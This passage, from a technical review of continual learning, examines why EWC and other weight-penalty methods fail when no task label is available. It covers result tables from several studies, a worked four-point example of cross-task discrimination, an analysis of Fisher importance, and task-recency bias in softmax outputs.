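| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

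When the task label is available on Split MNIST, EWC recovers most of the accuracy that sequential fine-tuning loses. In the class-incremental setting, where the label is withheld, EWC gains a tenth of a percentage point over fine-tuning. Joint training loses less than two points when the label is withheld, so a network of this size can tell all ten digits apart without the label if it trains on them together.

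Withholding the task label does not always reduce accuracy much. On permuted MNIST, EWC scores 94.7% with the label and 94.3% without it when the model only has to identify the digit. Its score drops to 25.0% when the model must also identify the permutation, which joint training does almost without error. Split MNIST is harder in the domain-incremental setting because the two possible answers are "first digit of its pair" and "second digit of its pair". If the pairs run in numerical order, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all share one answer though they look little alike. The penalty methods score only about five points above sequential fine-tuning in this setting.

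Learning without Forgetting scores below sequential fine-tuning on permuted MNIST in two of the three settings, probably because images scrambled in a new way are a poor substitute for the old ones.

Van de Ven and colleagues repeated the Split MNIST comparison in 2022 with similar results (EWC scored 20.6% in the class-incremental setting) and added Split CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, their network began with layers pretrained on ten other classes, which they kept fixed. With the task label, EWC reached 76.3%, about 15 points above sequential fine-tuning and 2 points below joint training. Without it, EWC scored 8.2%, against 7.7% for sequential fine-tuning. Removing the label lowered EWC's accuracy by 68 points and joint training's by 29.

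With 100 stored images per class, a fifth of the training data, replay scored 76.4% when the task label was available, almost the same as EWC. Without the label, it scored 37.6%, more than four times EWC's score. Testing only with the label would have made the two methods look equally good.

### One head or three

The tasks in Split MNIST all consist of handwritten digits. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, used tasks that look less alike. Their network learned handwritten digits (MNIST), then items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST). Each dataset has ten classes, for a total of 30.

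Lesort and colleagues tested two versions of the network: one with three heads that received the task label at test time and so chose among ten classes, and one with a single head that received no label and chose among all 30. They trained for five passes through each dataset and tested on the three test sets combined. Besides standard EWC, they tried EWC-KFAC, a version that accounts for some interactions between weights, and orthogonal gradient descent, which protects old tasks by altering the gradient instead of adding a penalty to the loss. They compared all three methods with sequential fine-tuning and with replay using 100 stored images per class.

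With three heads, the protective methods did significantly better than sequential fine-tuning, but with one head they were ineffective. EWC-KFAC did somewhat better than the other two, but its advantage was unstable and it remained far behind replay, which did well in both versions. Without a task label, even a sequence of digits, then clothing, then Japanese characters was therefore too hard for these methods.

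Lesort and colleagues also plotted how the single-head network's feature extractor represented 200 test images. Only the network trained with replay placed images from different datasets in clearly separate groups. A plot this small is weak evidence, but it suggests that the problem starts before the output layer.

Lesort and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that worked best with three heads and reused them with one. A separate search might have raised the single-head results. But van de Ven and Tolias did run such a search, and EWC still failed on Split MNIST, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure.

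### Less forgetting, same accuracy

In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) extended the class-incremental comparison to four benchmarks, with ten runs each. The new benchmark, CORe50, contains images of everyday objects, divided here into five tasks.

| Final accuracy (%) | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
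|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.92 | 18.74 | 7.96 | 18.65 |
| EWC | 19.93 | 18.77 | 8.41 | 18.70 |
| SI | 19.88 | 18.00 | 9.32 | 18.61 |
| Distillation | 19.87 | 18.31 | 9.79 | 19.35 |
| Joint training | 98.23 | 82.07 | 54.08 | 71.85 |

EWC's largest gain over sequential fine-tuning is less than half a percentage point. The distillation row is for a newer method related to Learning without Forgetting. It scores 9.79% on Split CIFAR-100, far below the 25.6% that van de Ven and colleagues obtained there with Learning without Forgetting itself, so distillation can probably do better than this row suggests.

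Khademi Nori and Kim also measured accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 after each task, with and without the task label. With the label, the network only has to compare two classes it learned together, so a drop in accuracy means it has forgotten something. The further drop when the label is removed comes mostly from task confusion, the error from failing to tell apart classes from different tasks. In the unprotected network, task confusion reduced accuracy more than forgetting did. EWC greatly reduced forgetting, but final accuracy without the label was just under 19%, the same as with no protection.

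Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) found a similar split between forgetting and final accuracy in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Split CIFAR-100 and measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks with the task label supplied. The last column of the table gives accuracy without the label.

| Method | Forgetting, with label (points) | Final accuracy, without label (%) |
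|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| EWC | 58.5 | 7.7 |
| Distillation | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Distillation and EWC | 7.8 | 22.7 |
| Joint training | 0 | 56.2 |

Distillation here means matching the old network's predictions, as in Learning without Forgetting. Adding EWC to it removed most of the remaining forgetting but lowered final accuracy. Some of that decline may have occurred because EWC's penalty on changing weights made new tasks harder to learn.

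EWC on its own did slightly worse than no protection at all. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because EWC hardly reduced forgetting even when the network had the task label. The penalty was probably too weak. Smith and colleagues tuned it on a short sequence of tasks to avoid using data from the whole sequence in advance.

### Language models, robots and X-rays

Tests from 2026 apply EWC to much larger pre-trained models. In many of these tests the input reveals the task, for example through a written instruction, so they fall somewhere between the settings with and without a task label.

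Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PASs-MoE*, trained an image-and-text model on seven kinds of question, one after another, including mathematics, art, medicine and science. Most of the methods kept the large model fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, shared by all seven tasks. The table shows average accuracy over all the tasks at the end of training, and accuracy on one of the earlier tasks and on the last task.

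| Final accuracy (%) | Average of seven tasks | Mathematics questions in text (earlier task) | Science questions with images (last task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, no protection | 28.24 | 0.00 | 83.52 |
| EWC | 30.19 | 16.78 | 83.52 |
| MAS | 30.34 | 19.48 | 78.74 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 30.20 | 18.98 | 81.68 |
| Replay | 42.05 | 40.64 | 78.25 |
| All weights trained, no protection | 36.39 | 37.89 | 84.07 |

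EWC added about 2 points to the average, while replay added nearly 14. Training all the model's weights with no protection against forgetting beat EWC with a shared adapter, so the choice of which weights to train mattered more than the penalty.

These results do not isolate the effect of a missing label. The model writes its answers as text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and a question about algebra is easy to recognise as mathematics. EWC also allowed substantial ordinary forgetting, with accuracy on the mathematics questions falling by 36 points. EWC's score on the last task is identical to the unprotected adapter's, which suggests the penalty was too weak to restrict learning much.

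In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) studied a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy already succeeded in 59.8% of trials on ten simulated tasks. They then trained it further on new demonstrations for five of the tasks where it was weak, and ran 500 trials for each method.

| Success rate (%) | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
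|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 28.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 |
| New data only, very small training steps | 62.8 | 34.4 | 91.2 |
| EWC | 61.4 | 32.0 | 90.8 |
| New data and all old data | 72.4 | 49.2 | 95.6 |

EWC prevented most of the damage to the other five tasks, but the robot learned little from the new demonstrations. Very small training steps, with no importance estimates, did about as well, and the 1.4-point gap is within chance for 500 trials. Stronger penalties did not help, because they protected old skills but hindered learning new ones. The written instruction identifies the task, so task confusion plays little part in this result, which concerns the trade-off between retention and learning.

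The evidence from chest X-rays is more limited. In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) trained on two large hospital datasets in turn and tested EWC only with the task label provided. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. EWC's score on the first dataset fell from 0.752 to 0.645 after training on the second, a loss of 0.107, although they report it as 0.133. They used one random seed and give no result for a network trained without the penalty, so the penalty's benefit is unknown.

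Kavitha and colleagues state that EWC cannot be used when the source of an X-ray is unknown. This limitation seems to come from their design, which gives each dataset its own head. Both datasets cover the same 14 findings, so a single shared head could have handled them without a task label, as in domain-incremental learning.

### Results above the floor

A model that makes no errors within a task but guesses the task at random would also score the 10% floor for ten equal tasks. Khademi Nori and Kim propose that penalty methods cannot score above 100% divided by the number of tasks, because these methods only train the network to compare classes within the same task.

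Their own results fit this proposal, but other results do not. EWC scored 25.0% on the ten tasks of permuted MNIST, and EWC-DR reached 29.4% on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. A network can choose the right task more often than chance even if its training does not reward this.

Khademi Nori and Kim acknowledge another exception, the survey *Class-incremental learning* by Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020). It compared methods on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with a network trained from random weights and no stored images from earlier tasks. Riemannian Walk, in the table below, is a penalty method from Chaudhry and colleagues.

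| Final accuracy (%) | With task label | Without task label |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 38.3 | 10.1 |
| EWC | 56.7 | 13.1 |
| SI | 53.1 | 13.6 |
| MAS | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| Riemannian Walk | 49.3 | 14.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 76.6 | 30.2 |

Without the label, the four methods that penalise weight changes gain 3 to 4 points over sequential fine-tuning. The gain is small, but it did not require tuning on later tasks, because Masana and colleagues chose the penalty strength at each task using only that task's data.

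While training on new classes, a network can reduce its loss by lowering the scores of all the old ones. Masana and colleagues prevented some of this by freezing the output weights of old classes, which the earlier tests did not do. That change alone raised the accuracy of sequential fine-tuning from 7.9% to 10.1%, so part of the improvement over the usual results does not come from importance estimates.

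The effect of combining EWC with stored images depended on the data. On the same ten tasks, replaying 2,000 stored images gave 37.9%, and adding EWC lowered this to 28.1%. With 1,000 people's faces divided into a sequence of 25 tasks, EWC with stored images did better than stored images alone. A penalty can therefore be useful in class-incremental learning when another method supplies examples of the old classes.

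Pre-training makes a bigger difference. When Smith and colleagues started from a pre-trained network, a plain penalty that treats all weights as equally important beat EWC and the other methods they compared, although it had performed poorly from random weights. On ImageNet-R, they applied this penalty to the self-attention blocks of a vision transformer, which relate different regions of an image to one another. It outperformed recent prompting methods, which keep the network fixed and learn small additional inputs for it. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024) also reports that EWC and SI improve methods that adapt a pre-trained model by training a small number of weights.

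A broadly pre-trained network can already distinguish many classes that later appear in separate tasks, so keeping its weights near their old values preserves some ability to compare them. A uniform penalty can protect this knowledge from the first task onwards, whereas EWC needs earlier data to measure each weight's importance. Smith and colleagues also changed the training loss to score each class separately instead of using softmax. Softmax makes old classes compete with new ones, which lowers the old classes' scores when no old examples are present.

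Pre-training does not guarantee success, however. Van de Ven and colleagues also used pre-trained layers in their network for Split CIFAR-100, but EWC scored only 8.2% without the task label. Those layers had been pre-trained on just ten classes, and the rest of the network was trained from scratch.

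## Telling apart classes learned in different tasks

Task confusion comes from a lack of cross-task discrimination, the ability to tell apart classes that never appeared together in training. Lesort and colleagues set out to prove that a network cannot learn this ability through weight penalties. They assume a perfect penalty, one that preserves everything the network learned about earlier tasks, and examine what the network still lacks.

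### The comparison that never gets trained

The output layer stores one list of numbers, or vector, for each class. To score class $i$, the network multiplies each feature of the input by the matching number in the vector $A_i$ and adds up the products. This sum is the inner product $\langle \phi(x), A_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the feature extractor computes for input $x$. The network classifies $x$ correctly when the input's own class beats every other class $j$:

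$$\langle \phi(x), A_{\text{own}} \rangle > \langle \phi(x), A_j \rangle.$$

Suppose again that the first task contains cats and chickens and the second contains dogs and ducks. Training on the first task makes the cat score higher than the chicken score on photos of cats. The perfect penalty then keeps the cat score higher on those photos, no matter how much the weights change later.

The second task adds vectors for dogs and ducks, so a photograph of a cat must now also get a higher score for cat than for dog. Training can measure or improve this comparison only when photographs of cats and the dog vector are available at the same time. They never are, because the dog vector does not exist yet during the first task and the photographs of cats are gone during the second.

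| | Compared with old classes (cat, chicken) | Compared with new classes (dog, duck) |
|---|---|---|
| Old photograph (a cat) | The penalty preserves the result | Nothing measures or trains it |
| New photograph (a dog) | Trained, if the loss covers all classes | Trained |

Training on the second task changes the dog vector and the features at every step, so it keeps changing how photographs of cats would score. The missing inequality can therefore become true even if it is false when the task starts, although Lesort and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm cannot change it. Because this training uses no evidence about cats, the inequality becomes true only by luck or because the classes are easy to separate.

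If the argument is correct, a network trained with a penalty should do well on old photographs as long as the new classes are not available as answers. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, tested almost exactly this on Split MNIST. They trained single-head networks with EWC and with variational continual learning (VCL), a Bayesian relative of EWC that stores a mean and a variance for each weight. Without a task label at test time, both methods got only the latest pair of digits right. When they kept the training the same but hid every test-time score except those of the correct task's two digits, every method succeeded.

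In their example, the network mistakes a handwritten 1 for a 7, a digit it learned more recently, but it can still tell a 1 from a 0.

The errors also favor recent classes, as expected from the argument. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), a network trained with online EWC on class-incremental Split MNIST misclassified almost all the digits from the first four tasks, mostly as one of the two digits from the last task. However, the same pattern would appear if the network generally scored recent classes too high, so this does not show that it lacks the knowledge to tell the digits apart.

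Farquhar and Gal also let the network go through the five tasks several times, and the penalty methods still did badly. This result is harder to explain, because on the second visit to the 1s, the vector for 7 already exists, so training can lower the score for 7 on images of 1s. A perfect penalty would preserve that improvement, so real penalties must also lose some comparisons that training does cover.

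Lesort and colleagues point out two further cases. If a task contains a single class, the network has no other class to compare it with and learns no useful distinction, so the penalty has nothing to protect. Likewise, an agent whose tasks use different sets of actions never learns to choose between actions from different tasks.

### Features that no single task requires

The problem can begin before the output layer. In an example from Lesort and colleagues, the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough to solve either task. After both tasks, the network has to tell white cats from white dogs by their shape, which neither task required it to learn.

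Comparing all four classes in the second task's loss does not fix this. The network now has to score a white dog higher as "white dog" than as "white cat", but it can do so by lowering the "white cat" score on every image. It does not need to learn what a dog looks like, because the second task's data has no cats for it to misclassify.

A feature that is useless in one task can also become misleading after the next. Suppose all the cats in the first task have pointed ears, so ear shape doesn't help tell the classes apart. In the second task, the white dogs have pointed ears and the black dogs have floppy ones. The network learns that pointed ears mean "white dog", so every cat's ears then count as evidence for the wrong class. Lesort and colleagues call this the feature-selection problem and suggest that it may explain why similar tasks tend to cause more forgetting.

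Permuted MNIST largely avoids the problem because each new scrambling makes the images unrecognisable to a network trained on the earlier ones. Farquhar and Gal argue that this makes the test unrealistically easy. In most applications, new inputs resemble old ones, so a model tends to make confident mistakes about them.

Lesort and colleagues illustrate two ways a network can confuse classes from different tasks. In the first case, the feature extractor is already perfect, and the four classes form four separate clusters on a plane. The network draws one line between the two clusters of the first task and another between the two clusters of the second. Neither line is trained to separate the first pair from the second, although such a line would be easy to draw. In the second case, the feature extractor is still learning and places the new classes on top of the old ones, so no line can separate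 them. Retraining the output layer with a few old examples could repair the first failure, but the second requires different features.

### An example with four points

Lesort and colleagues also give a numerical example, small enough to check by hand. There is no feature extractor, and each input is a point with two coordinates. The first task has one point in class 0, $x_0 = (-1, 1)$, and one in class 1, $x_1 = (1, 1)$. Training finds the class vectors

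$$A_0 = (-1, 0), \qquad A_1 = (1, 0).$$

The score of $x_0$ is $(-1)(-1) + (1)(0) = 1$ for class 0 and $-1$ for class 1. For $x_1$ the scores are swapped, so both points are classified correctly. Lesort and colleagues then freeze both vectors to imitate a perfect penalty.

The second task has the points $x_2 = (0, -2)$ in class 2 and $x_3 = (-3, -2)$ in class 3. Training finds

$$A_2 = (1, 2), \qquad A_3 = (-1, 3).$$

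The point $x_2$ scores $-4$ for class 2 and $-6$ for class 3, while $x_3$ scores $-7$ and $-3$, so both are again classified correctly. But $x_0$ scores $(-1)(-1) + (1)(3) = 4$ for class 3, which is higher than its score of 1 for its own class. Lesort and colleagues discuss only this error, but comparing all four scores for every point gives a worse result.

| Point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Answer without task label |
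|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Class 3 |
| $x_1$ | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Class 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | Tie between 0 and 1 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | Class 0 |

The classifier gets all four points right with the task label and none without it. It has not forgotten the first task, since the scores that solved that task are unchanged.

The output layer could have solved the whole problem. One solution is to set each class vector to its own data point, scaled to a length of 1. A point's inner product with a unit vector is largest when they have the same direction. The four points all lie in different directions, so each scores highest for its own class. For example, $x_0$ scores 1.41 for class 0, and its next-highest score is 0.28, for class 3.

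The penalty does not rule out a solution either. With $A_0$ and $A_1$ frozen at their old values, the scaled vectors $A_2 = (0, -1)$ and $A_3 = (-0.83, -0.55)$ still classify all four points correctly.

The example is unfair to penalty methods in one respect, because the second task compares only classes 2 and 3. A single-head network would normally compare all four classes, which would reveal that $x_2$ and $x_3$ score higher for the old classes than for their own. This helps but does not guarantee success. Suppose $A_2 = (0, -1)$ and $A_3 = (-2, 0)$. The scores for the four classes are then 0, 0, 2 and 0 for $x_2$, and 3, −3, 2 and 6 for $x_3$, so the network classifies both new points correctly. It also classifies the old point $x_1$ correctly, but $x_0$ scores 2 for class 3 and only 1 for class 0. This solution and the previous one both pass every check that the second task's data allows,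 but only this one misclassifies an old point.

### A loss for every pair of classes

Khademi Nori and Kim turned the same idea into a mathematical framework. They treat a classifier with $N$ classes as a collection of two-class classifiers, one for each pair of classes, and arrange the pairs' losses in a square table. If one task contains cats and chickens and another contains dogs and ducks, the cat–chicken and dog–duck losses lie in blocks along the diagonal, and the losses for the other four pairs, such as cat–dog, lie outside these blocks.

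Most pairs of classes come from different tasks. Split MNIST divides ten digits into five tasks of two, so only five of its $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs are within a task, and the other 40 are across tasks. With 100 classes in ten equal tasks, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs are across tasks. Errors need not be proportional to these counts, because some pairs are much easier to tell apart than others.

The framework defines a class-incremental classifier as one that minimises only the diagonal blocks, one after another. Khademi Nori and Kim call it "CF-optimal", after catastrophic forgetting, if it reaches the lowest possible sum of within-task losses and so forgets as little as possible. A fully optimal classifier minimises the sum of all the losses in the table. Their Infeasibility Theorem states that a CF-optimal classifier is not fully optimal if these two sums are incompatible, meaning that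 they reach their minimums at different weights and each has a non-zero slope at the other's minimum.

The proof assumes that the slope of the full sum is not zero at the weights that minimise the within-task sum. The full sum can therefore still decrease, so those weights do not minimise it. The proof is valid, but its assumption already contains the conclusion. Khademi Nori and Kim defend the assumption by arguing that networks always forget when they learn new tasks, which they take as evidence that the losses of different tasks conflict. The theorem requires a conflict between the within-task sum and the full sum, which forgetting does not establish.

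The argument also depends heavily on its definition of the classifier. A single-head network that compares all classes in its loss learns part of the cat–dog distinction, because it learns to score photographs of dogs higher for dog than for cat. It lacks only the same training on photographs of cats. Methods that replay old images train the network on both and do not fit the definition.

There is also a problem with the formula for the losses in the table. Khademi Nori and Kim define the loss for classes $k$ and $l$ as the whole classifier's ordinary loss on the examples of both classes, divided by $N - 1$. If $L_k$ is the loss on the examples of class $k$, this amounts to

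$$\rho_{kl} = \frac{L_k + L_l}{N - 1}.$$

With four classes, the cat–chicken and dog–duck entries add up to $(L_{\text{cat}} + L_{\text{chicken}} + L_{\text{dog}} + L_{\text{duck}})/3$, a third of the total loss, so the same weights minimise both. The same is true whenever all tasks have the same number of classes, so the two sums are then never incompatible and the theorem does not apply.

The framework makes more sense if each entry compares only two scores. On an example of class $k$, the loss could be $\log(1 + e^{z_l - z_k})$, which depends only on $z_k$ and $z_l$. This fits the description of the entries as two-class classifiers. In the original four-point example, the correct class scores higher in all four comparisons within tasks. In the eight comparisons across tasks, it scores lower in six and ties in two.

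The conjecture that accuracy cannot exceed 100% divided by the number of tasks, $T$, does not follow from the theorem under either reading. The theorem establishes that a classifier is not optimal, but not how far from optimal it is. For two tasks the conjectured limit is 50%, but the two alternative solutions above classify 75% and 100% of the four points correctly, because a classifier can get comparisons right even when it was not trained on them.

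Some of the results described earlier exceed this limit, most clearly those of Liu and Chang. With five equal tasks, the limit would be 20%.

| Final accuracy without task label (%) | EWC | Online EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 equal tasks | 17.80 | 26.13 | 29.45 | 46.89 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 5 equal tasks | 20.78 | 26.64 | 45.33 | 54.80 |

A network that learned the first task perfectly and then stopped learning would score only 20%, so rigidity alone cannot explain the higher scores. These networks must often distinguish classes from different tasks correctly, despite never having trained on those classes together.

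### What exact Bayesian updating would keep

The derivation of EWC seems to contradict the argument that the missing comparison cannot be trained. In that derivation, carrying over the exact posterior loses nothing compared with joint training, which does learn to tell cats from dogs. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) note in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* that this reasoning is compatible with class-incremental learning as long as the model assigns probabilities to all the classes from the start. On Split MNIST, the model would have ten outputs even while learning only 0 and 1.

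This removes one premise of Lesort and colleagues' argument, that the vectors of later classes do not exist during the first task. If they do exist, the first task provides evidence about them. In the four-point example, if the network has all four class vectors from the beginning and $A_2$ and $A_3$ are zero, softmax gives $x_0$ a 53% probability of belonging to class 0. With $A_2 = (1, 2)$ and $A_3 = (-1, 3)$, that probability falls to 4.5%. These two vectors would therefore be implausible under the exact posterior before any example of class 2 or 3 arrived.

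EWC discards most of this information. It reduces the posterior to one setting of the weights and one importance for each weight, and the importances of the weights that matter here are close to zero. They are close to zero because the exact Fisher information, which van de Ven recommends, is defined as an average over the answers the network itself would give.

Take the weight that connects feature $h_j$ to the score of class $k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gives to that class. If the answer is $k$, the log-probability has slope $(1 - p_k)h_j$ with respect to this weight. If the answer is any other class, the slope is $-p_k h_j$. The first case has probability $p_k$ and the second has probability $1 - p_k$, so the average squared slope for one input is

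$$p_k(1 - p_k)^2 h_j^2 + (1 - p_k)\,p_k^2 h_j^2 = p_k(1 - p_k)\,h_j^2.$$

The weight's importance is the average of this quantity over all the old inputs. It is largest when the network gives the class a probability near one half, and close to zero when that probability is near zero or one. During the first task, the classes of later tasks are never the right answer, so training pushes their probabilities towards zero. EWC then assigns their weights little importance and barely restricts changes to them. But later changes to these weights can make the network score 7 above 1 on an image of a 1.

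We can calculate the size of the error for a single weight. Suppose its input feature has a value of 1, and on an old image the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% and a future class 0.1%. The importance is about 0.001. If training on the next task raises the future class's score by 10, the network gets the old image wrong, and its loss on that image rises by about 3.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the EWC penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.05$, about 60 times too small. The loss is nearly flat around the old weights and becomes steep only further away, where EWC doesn't measure it. A larger $\lambda$ would increase the penalty for changing this weight, but also for changing every other weight in the network.

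Lesort and colleagues describe the usual design as adding outputs for new classes only as those classes arrive. In this design, the weights of the new outputs have no importance.

More accurate approximations might preserve more of the posterior, but they are difficult to make for neural networks, even on tiny problems. Kessler and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights from very nearly the true posterior. They trained a network with ten hidden units to separate circles from squares on a plane in five successive tasks. After each task, they fitted a flexible distribution with several peaks to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. The network classified every test point correctly when trained on all five tasks together, but when trained on them in sequence, it forgot the earlier tasks and did worse than VCL with a separate head for each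 task.

Kessler and colleagues attribute the failure to fitting a distribution to the samples. The fitted distribution gave almost no probability to some weight settings that the true posterior allowed and the next task needed. This supports the view that the compression caused the failure, not the Bayesian rule. It is only indirect evidence about cross-task discrimination because every task had the same two answers. The compressed posterior failed even on this domain-incremental problem, which is usually an easier kind.

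Even exact updating can do no better than joint training of the same model. Kessler and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can represent only one average. The first task's data is centred on −1 and the second task's on +1. With equal amounts of data from each task, the exact answer is close to 0, which is wrong for both. If the second task has three times as much data, the answer moves to about 0.5. No remedy for forgetting can help, because the model cannot represent both tasks.

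### Removing cross-task features

In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy a network loses when it never learns features that separate classes from different tasks. They did this by removing those features from a replay method. Replay suits the experiment because it brings old and new classes together, so the researchers can control whether the network compares them.

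The experiment used a ResNet-32, a small image classifier, trained from random weights on CIFAR-100, with a fixed number of images stored from each class. In one version, the loss compared each image's correct class with all the classes seen so far. In the other, it compared the correct class only with classes from the same task, even for replayed images, so it never trained the feature extractor to separate classes from different tasks. After each task, both versions froze the feature extractor and retrained the output layer on the stored images, using a loss that compared all the classes seen so far. The difference between the versions therefore comes from the features, not the output layer.

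| Final accuracy without task label (%) | 10 tasks: with cross-task features | 10 tasks: without | 20 tasks: with cross-task features | 20 tasks: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stored images per class | 19.1 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| 20 stored images per class | 40.55 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| All images | 66.8 | 56.6 | 67.0 | 51.8 |

With 20 stored images per class, a common amount in such experiments, cross-task features add almost 6 points on ten tasks and more than 7 on twenty. With all the images, they add about 10 points on ten tasks and 15 on twenty. More tasks mean fewer classes in each, so a network that only learns to separate classes within tasks can do so with less varied features.

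With five stored images per class, the order reverses. The 1-point difference on ten tasks is smaller than the variation between runs, but the difference grows to 2.6 points on twenty tasks. Five old images per class are probably too few to teach the network what separates old classes from new ones, while hundreds of new images per class push the old scores down and distort the features. Comparing each image only with the classes in its own task avoids this problem. Training a network to compare classes across tasks can therefore do more harm than good when there is very little old data.

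Features learned only within tasks are still surprisingly useful, giving 56.6% accuracy on ten tasks when the output layer is trained on all the images. The white cats and dogs are an extreme case because colour alone solves both tasks. Telling apart ten kinds of object usually requires shape, texture and colour, which also help to distinguish the objects in other tasks.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that a lack of cross-task features is not the main reason replay falls short of training with all the data. Giving the version without these features all the images raises its accuracy from 34.8% to 56.6%, and adding the features then raises it by only 10 more points. They found the same pattern on ImageNet-Subset with 25 tasks. They attribute most of the remaining gap to weaker features within each task, because the tasks cannot learn from each other as they do in joint training.

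However, their experiment measures cross-task features, not cross-task discrimination as a whole. Both versions learn to compare classes from different tasks when they retrain the output layer. The version with all the images also has far more examples to learn from in this step, so some of the 22 points probably come from better comparisons across tasks. A penalty method stores no images and skips this step.

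Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also counted how often the network chose a class from the correct task, whether or not the class itself was correct. In both versions, this figure kept rising as they stored more images, but the gap between the versions stopped growing at about 50 images per class. Accuracy when the network was given the task label also rose, which supports their view that better features within tasks also help the network identify the task.

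### Forgetting on a fixed set of classes

In the class-incremental setting, the usual forgetting measure can rise because the model has more classes to choose from, even if it is no worse at choosing among the original ones.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues remove this effect by keeping the set of possible answers fixed. They define cumulative accuracy, $b_k^t$, as the accuracy of the model after task $t$ on all test images from tasks 1 to $k$, when it may choose only among the classes of those tasks. Cumulative forgetting is the best value so far minus the current one:

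$$\max_{i \le t} b_k^i - b_k^t.$$

If the model starts to label a cat photo as a dog, cumulative forgetting for the first task does not change as long as the model still scores cat above chicken. For larger $k$, the measure includes comparisons across tasks, but only among classes the model has already had to tell apart.

The two measures gave very different results for the replay method with cross-task features.

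| Average forgetting on CIFAR-100 (points) | 10 tasks: usual measure | 10 tasks: cumulative | 20 tasks: usual measure | 20 tasks: cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stored images per class | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 stored images per class | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 stored images per class | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 stored images per class | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

With 20 images per class, the network hardly gets worse at telling apart the classes it has already learned. Overall accuracy falls because each new task adds classes to choose from, and the network never becomes good at distinguishing the larger set. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of poor performance in the class-incremental setting. With all the images available, cumulative accuracy even rose during training, so learning later tasks improved performance on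 earlier ones.

A network that never learned to separate the classes of the first five tasks has little accuracy to lose on them, so low cumulative forgetting with a very small memory is weak evidence that the network retained those classes. It is also weak evidence about penalty methods, because the output layer in this experiment was retrained on stored images after every task. A network trained with plain EWC can still forget a great deal within a task when the penalty is too weak, as happened in Smith and colleagues' experiment.

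## Recalibrating outputs on past tasks

A network can have the information it needs to recognise a cat and still answer "dog" because its dog scores are too high on every picture. Recalibration on past tasks means using evidence about old tasks to readjust the outputs after new learning, so that old and new classes can be compared fairly, but penalty methods don't include this step.

Recalibration on past tasks has to change predictions, which calibration in the usual sense does not. In most of machine learning, "calibration" means making probabilities match observed frequencies, so a calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. Dividing every score by 2 can make an overconfident network better calibrated, but it changes no predictions because the highest score stays the highest.

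### Why recent classes score too high

Task-recency bias, the tendency to give the latest classes scores that are too high, follows from the gradient of the softmax loss. For one training image, let $z_k$ be the score of class $k$, $p_k$ its probability, and $y_k$ a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

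and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. In the second task every image shows a dog or a duck, so $y_k$ is always 0 for cats and chickens and their slope is always positive. Each step lowers both of their scores, and no photograph of a cat ever pushes the cat score back up.

Suppose that at the start of the second task a photograph of a dog scores 3 for cat, 1 for chicken, and 0 for dog and duck. The probabilities are 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. A step of size 1 on the scores lowers cat by 0.81, chicken by 0.11 and duck by 0.04, and raises dog by 0.96. The changes always add up to zero, so the new classes, dog and duck, together gain the 0.92 that cat and chicken lose.

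The damage extends to other pictures because the network uses the same weights for a class on every image and usually adds the same offset to its score. Lowering the cat offset therefore lowers the cat score on photographs of cats too, and lowering the cat weights does the same wherever cats and dogs share features. The downward pressure on the old classes' scores weakens once those classes have almost no probability on new images, but by then their scores may be too far below the new classes' scores for the network to classify a photograph of a cat correctly.

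Replaying a small store of past examples reduces the bias toward newer classes but doesn't remove it. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues note that newer classes still tend to end up with larger weights and offsets. A penalty can hold the output weights for old classes in place, but it has no earlier values to hold the new classes' weights to, so the new classes' scores can keep rising.

### When subtracting a constant is enough

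The table below gives invented scores for four photographs after the second task. The last column is the highest score for a new class (dog or duck) minus the highest score for an old class (cat or chicken).

| Photograph | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Duck | Lead of new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
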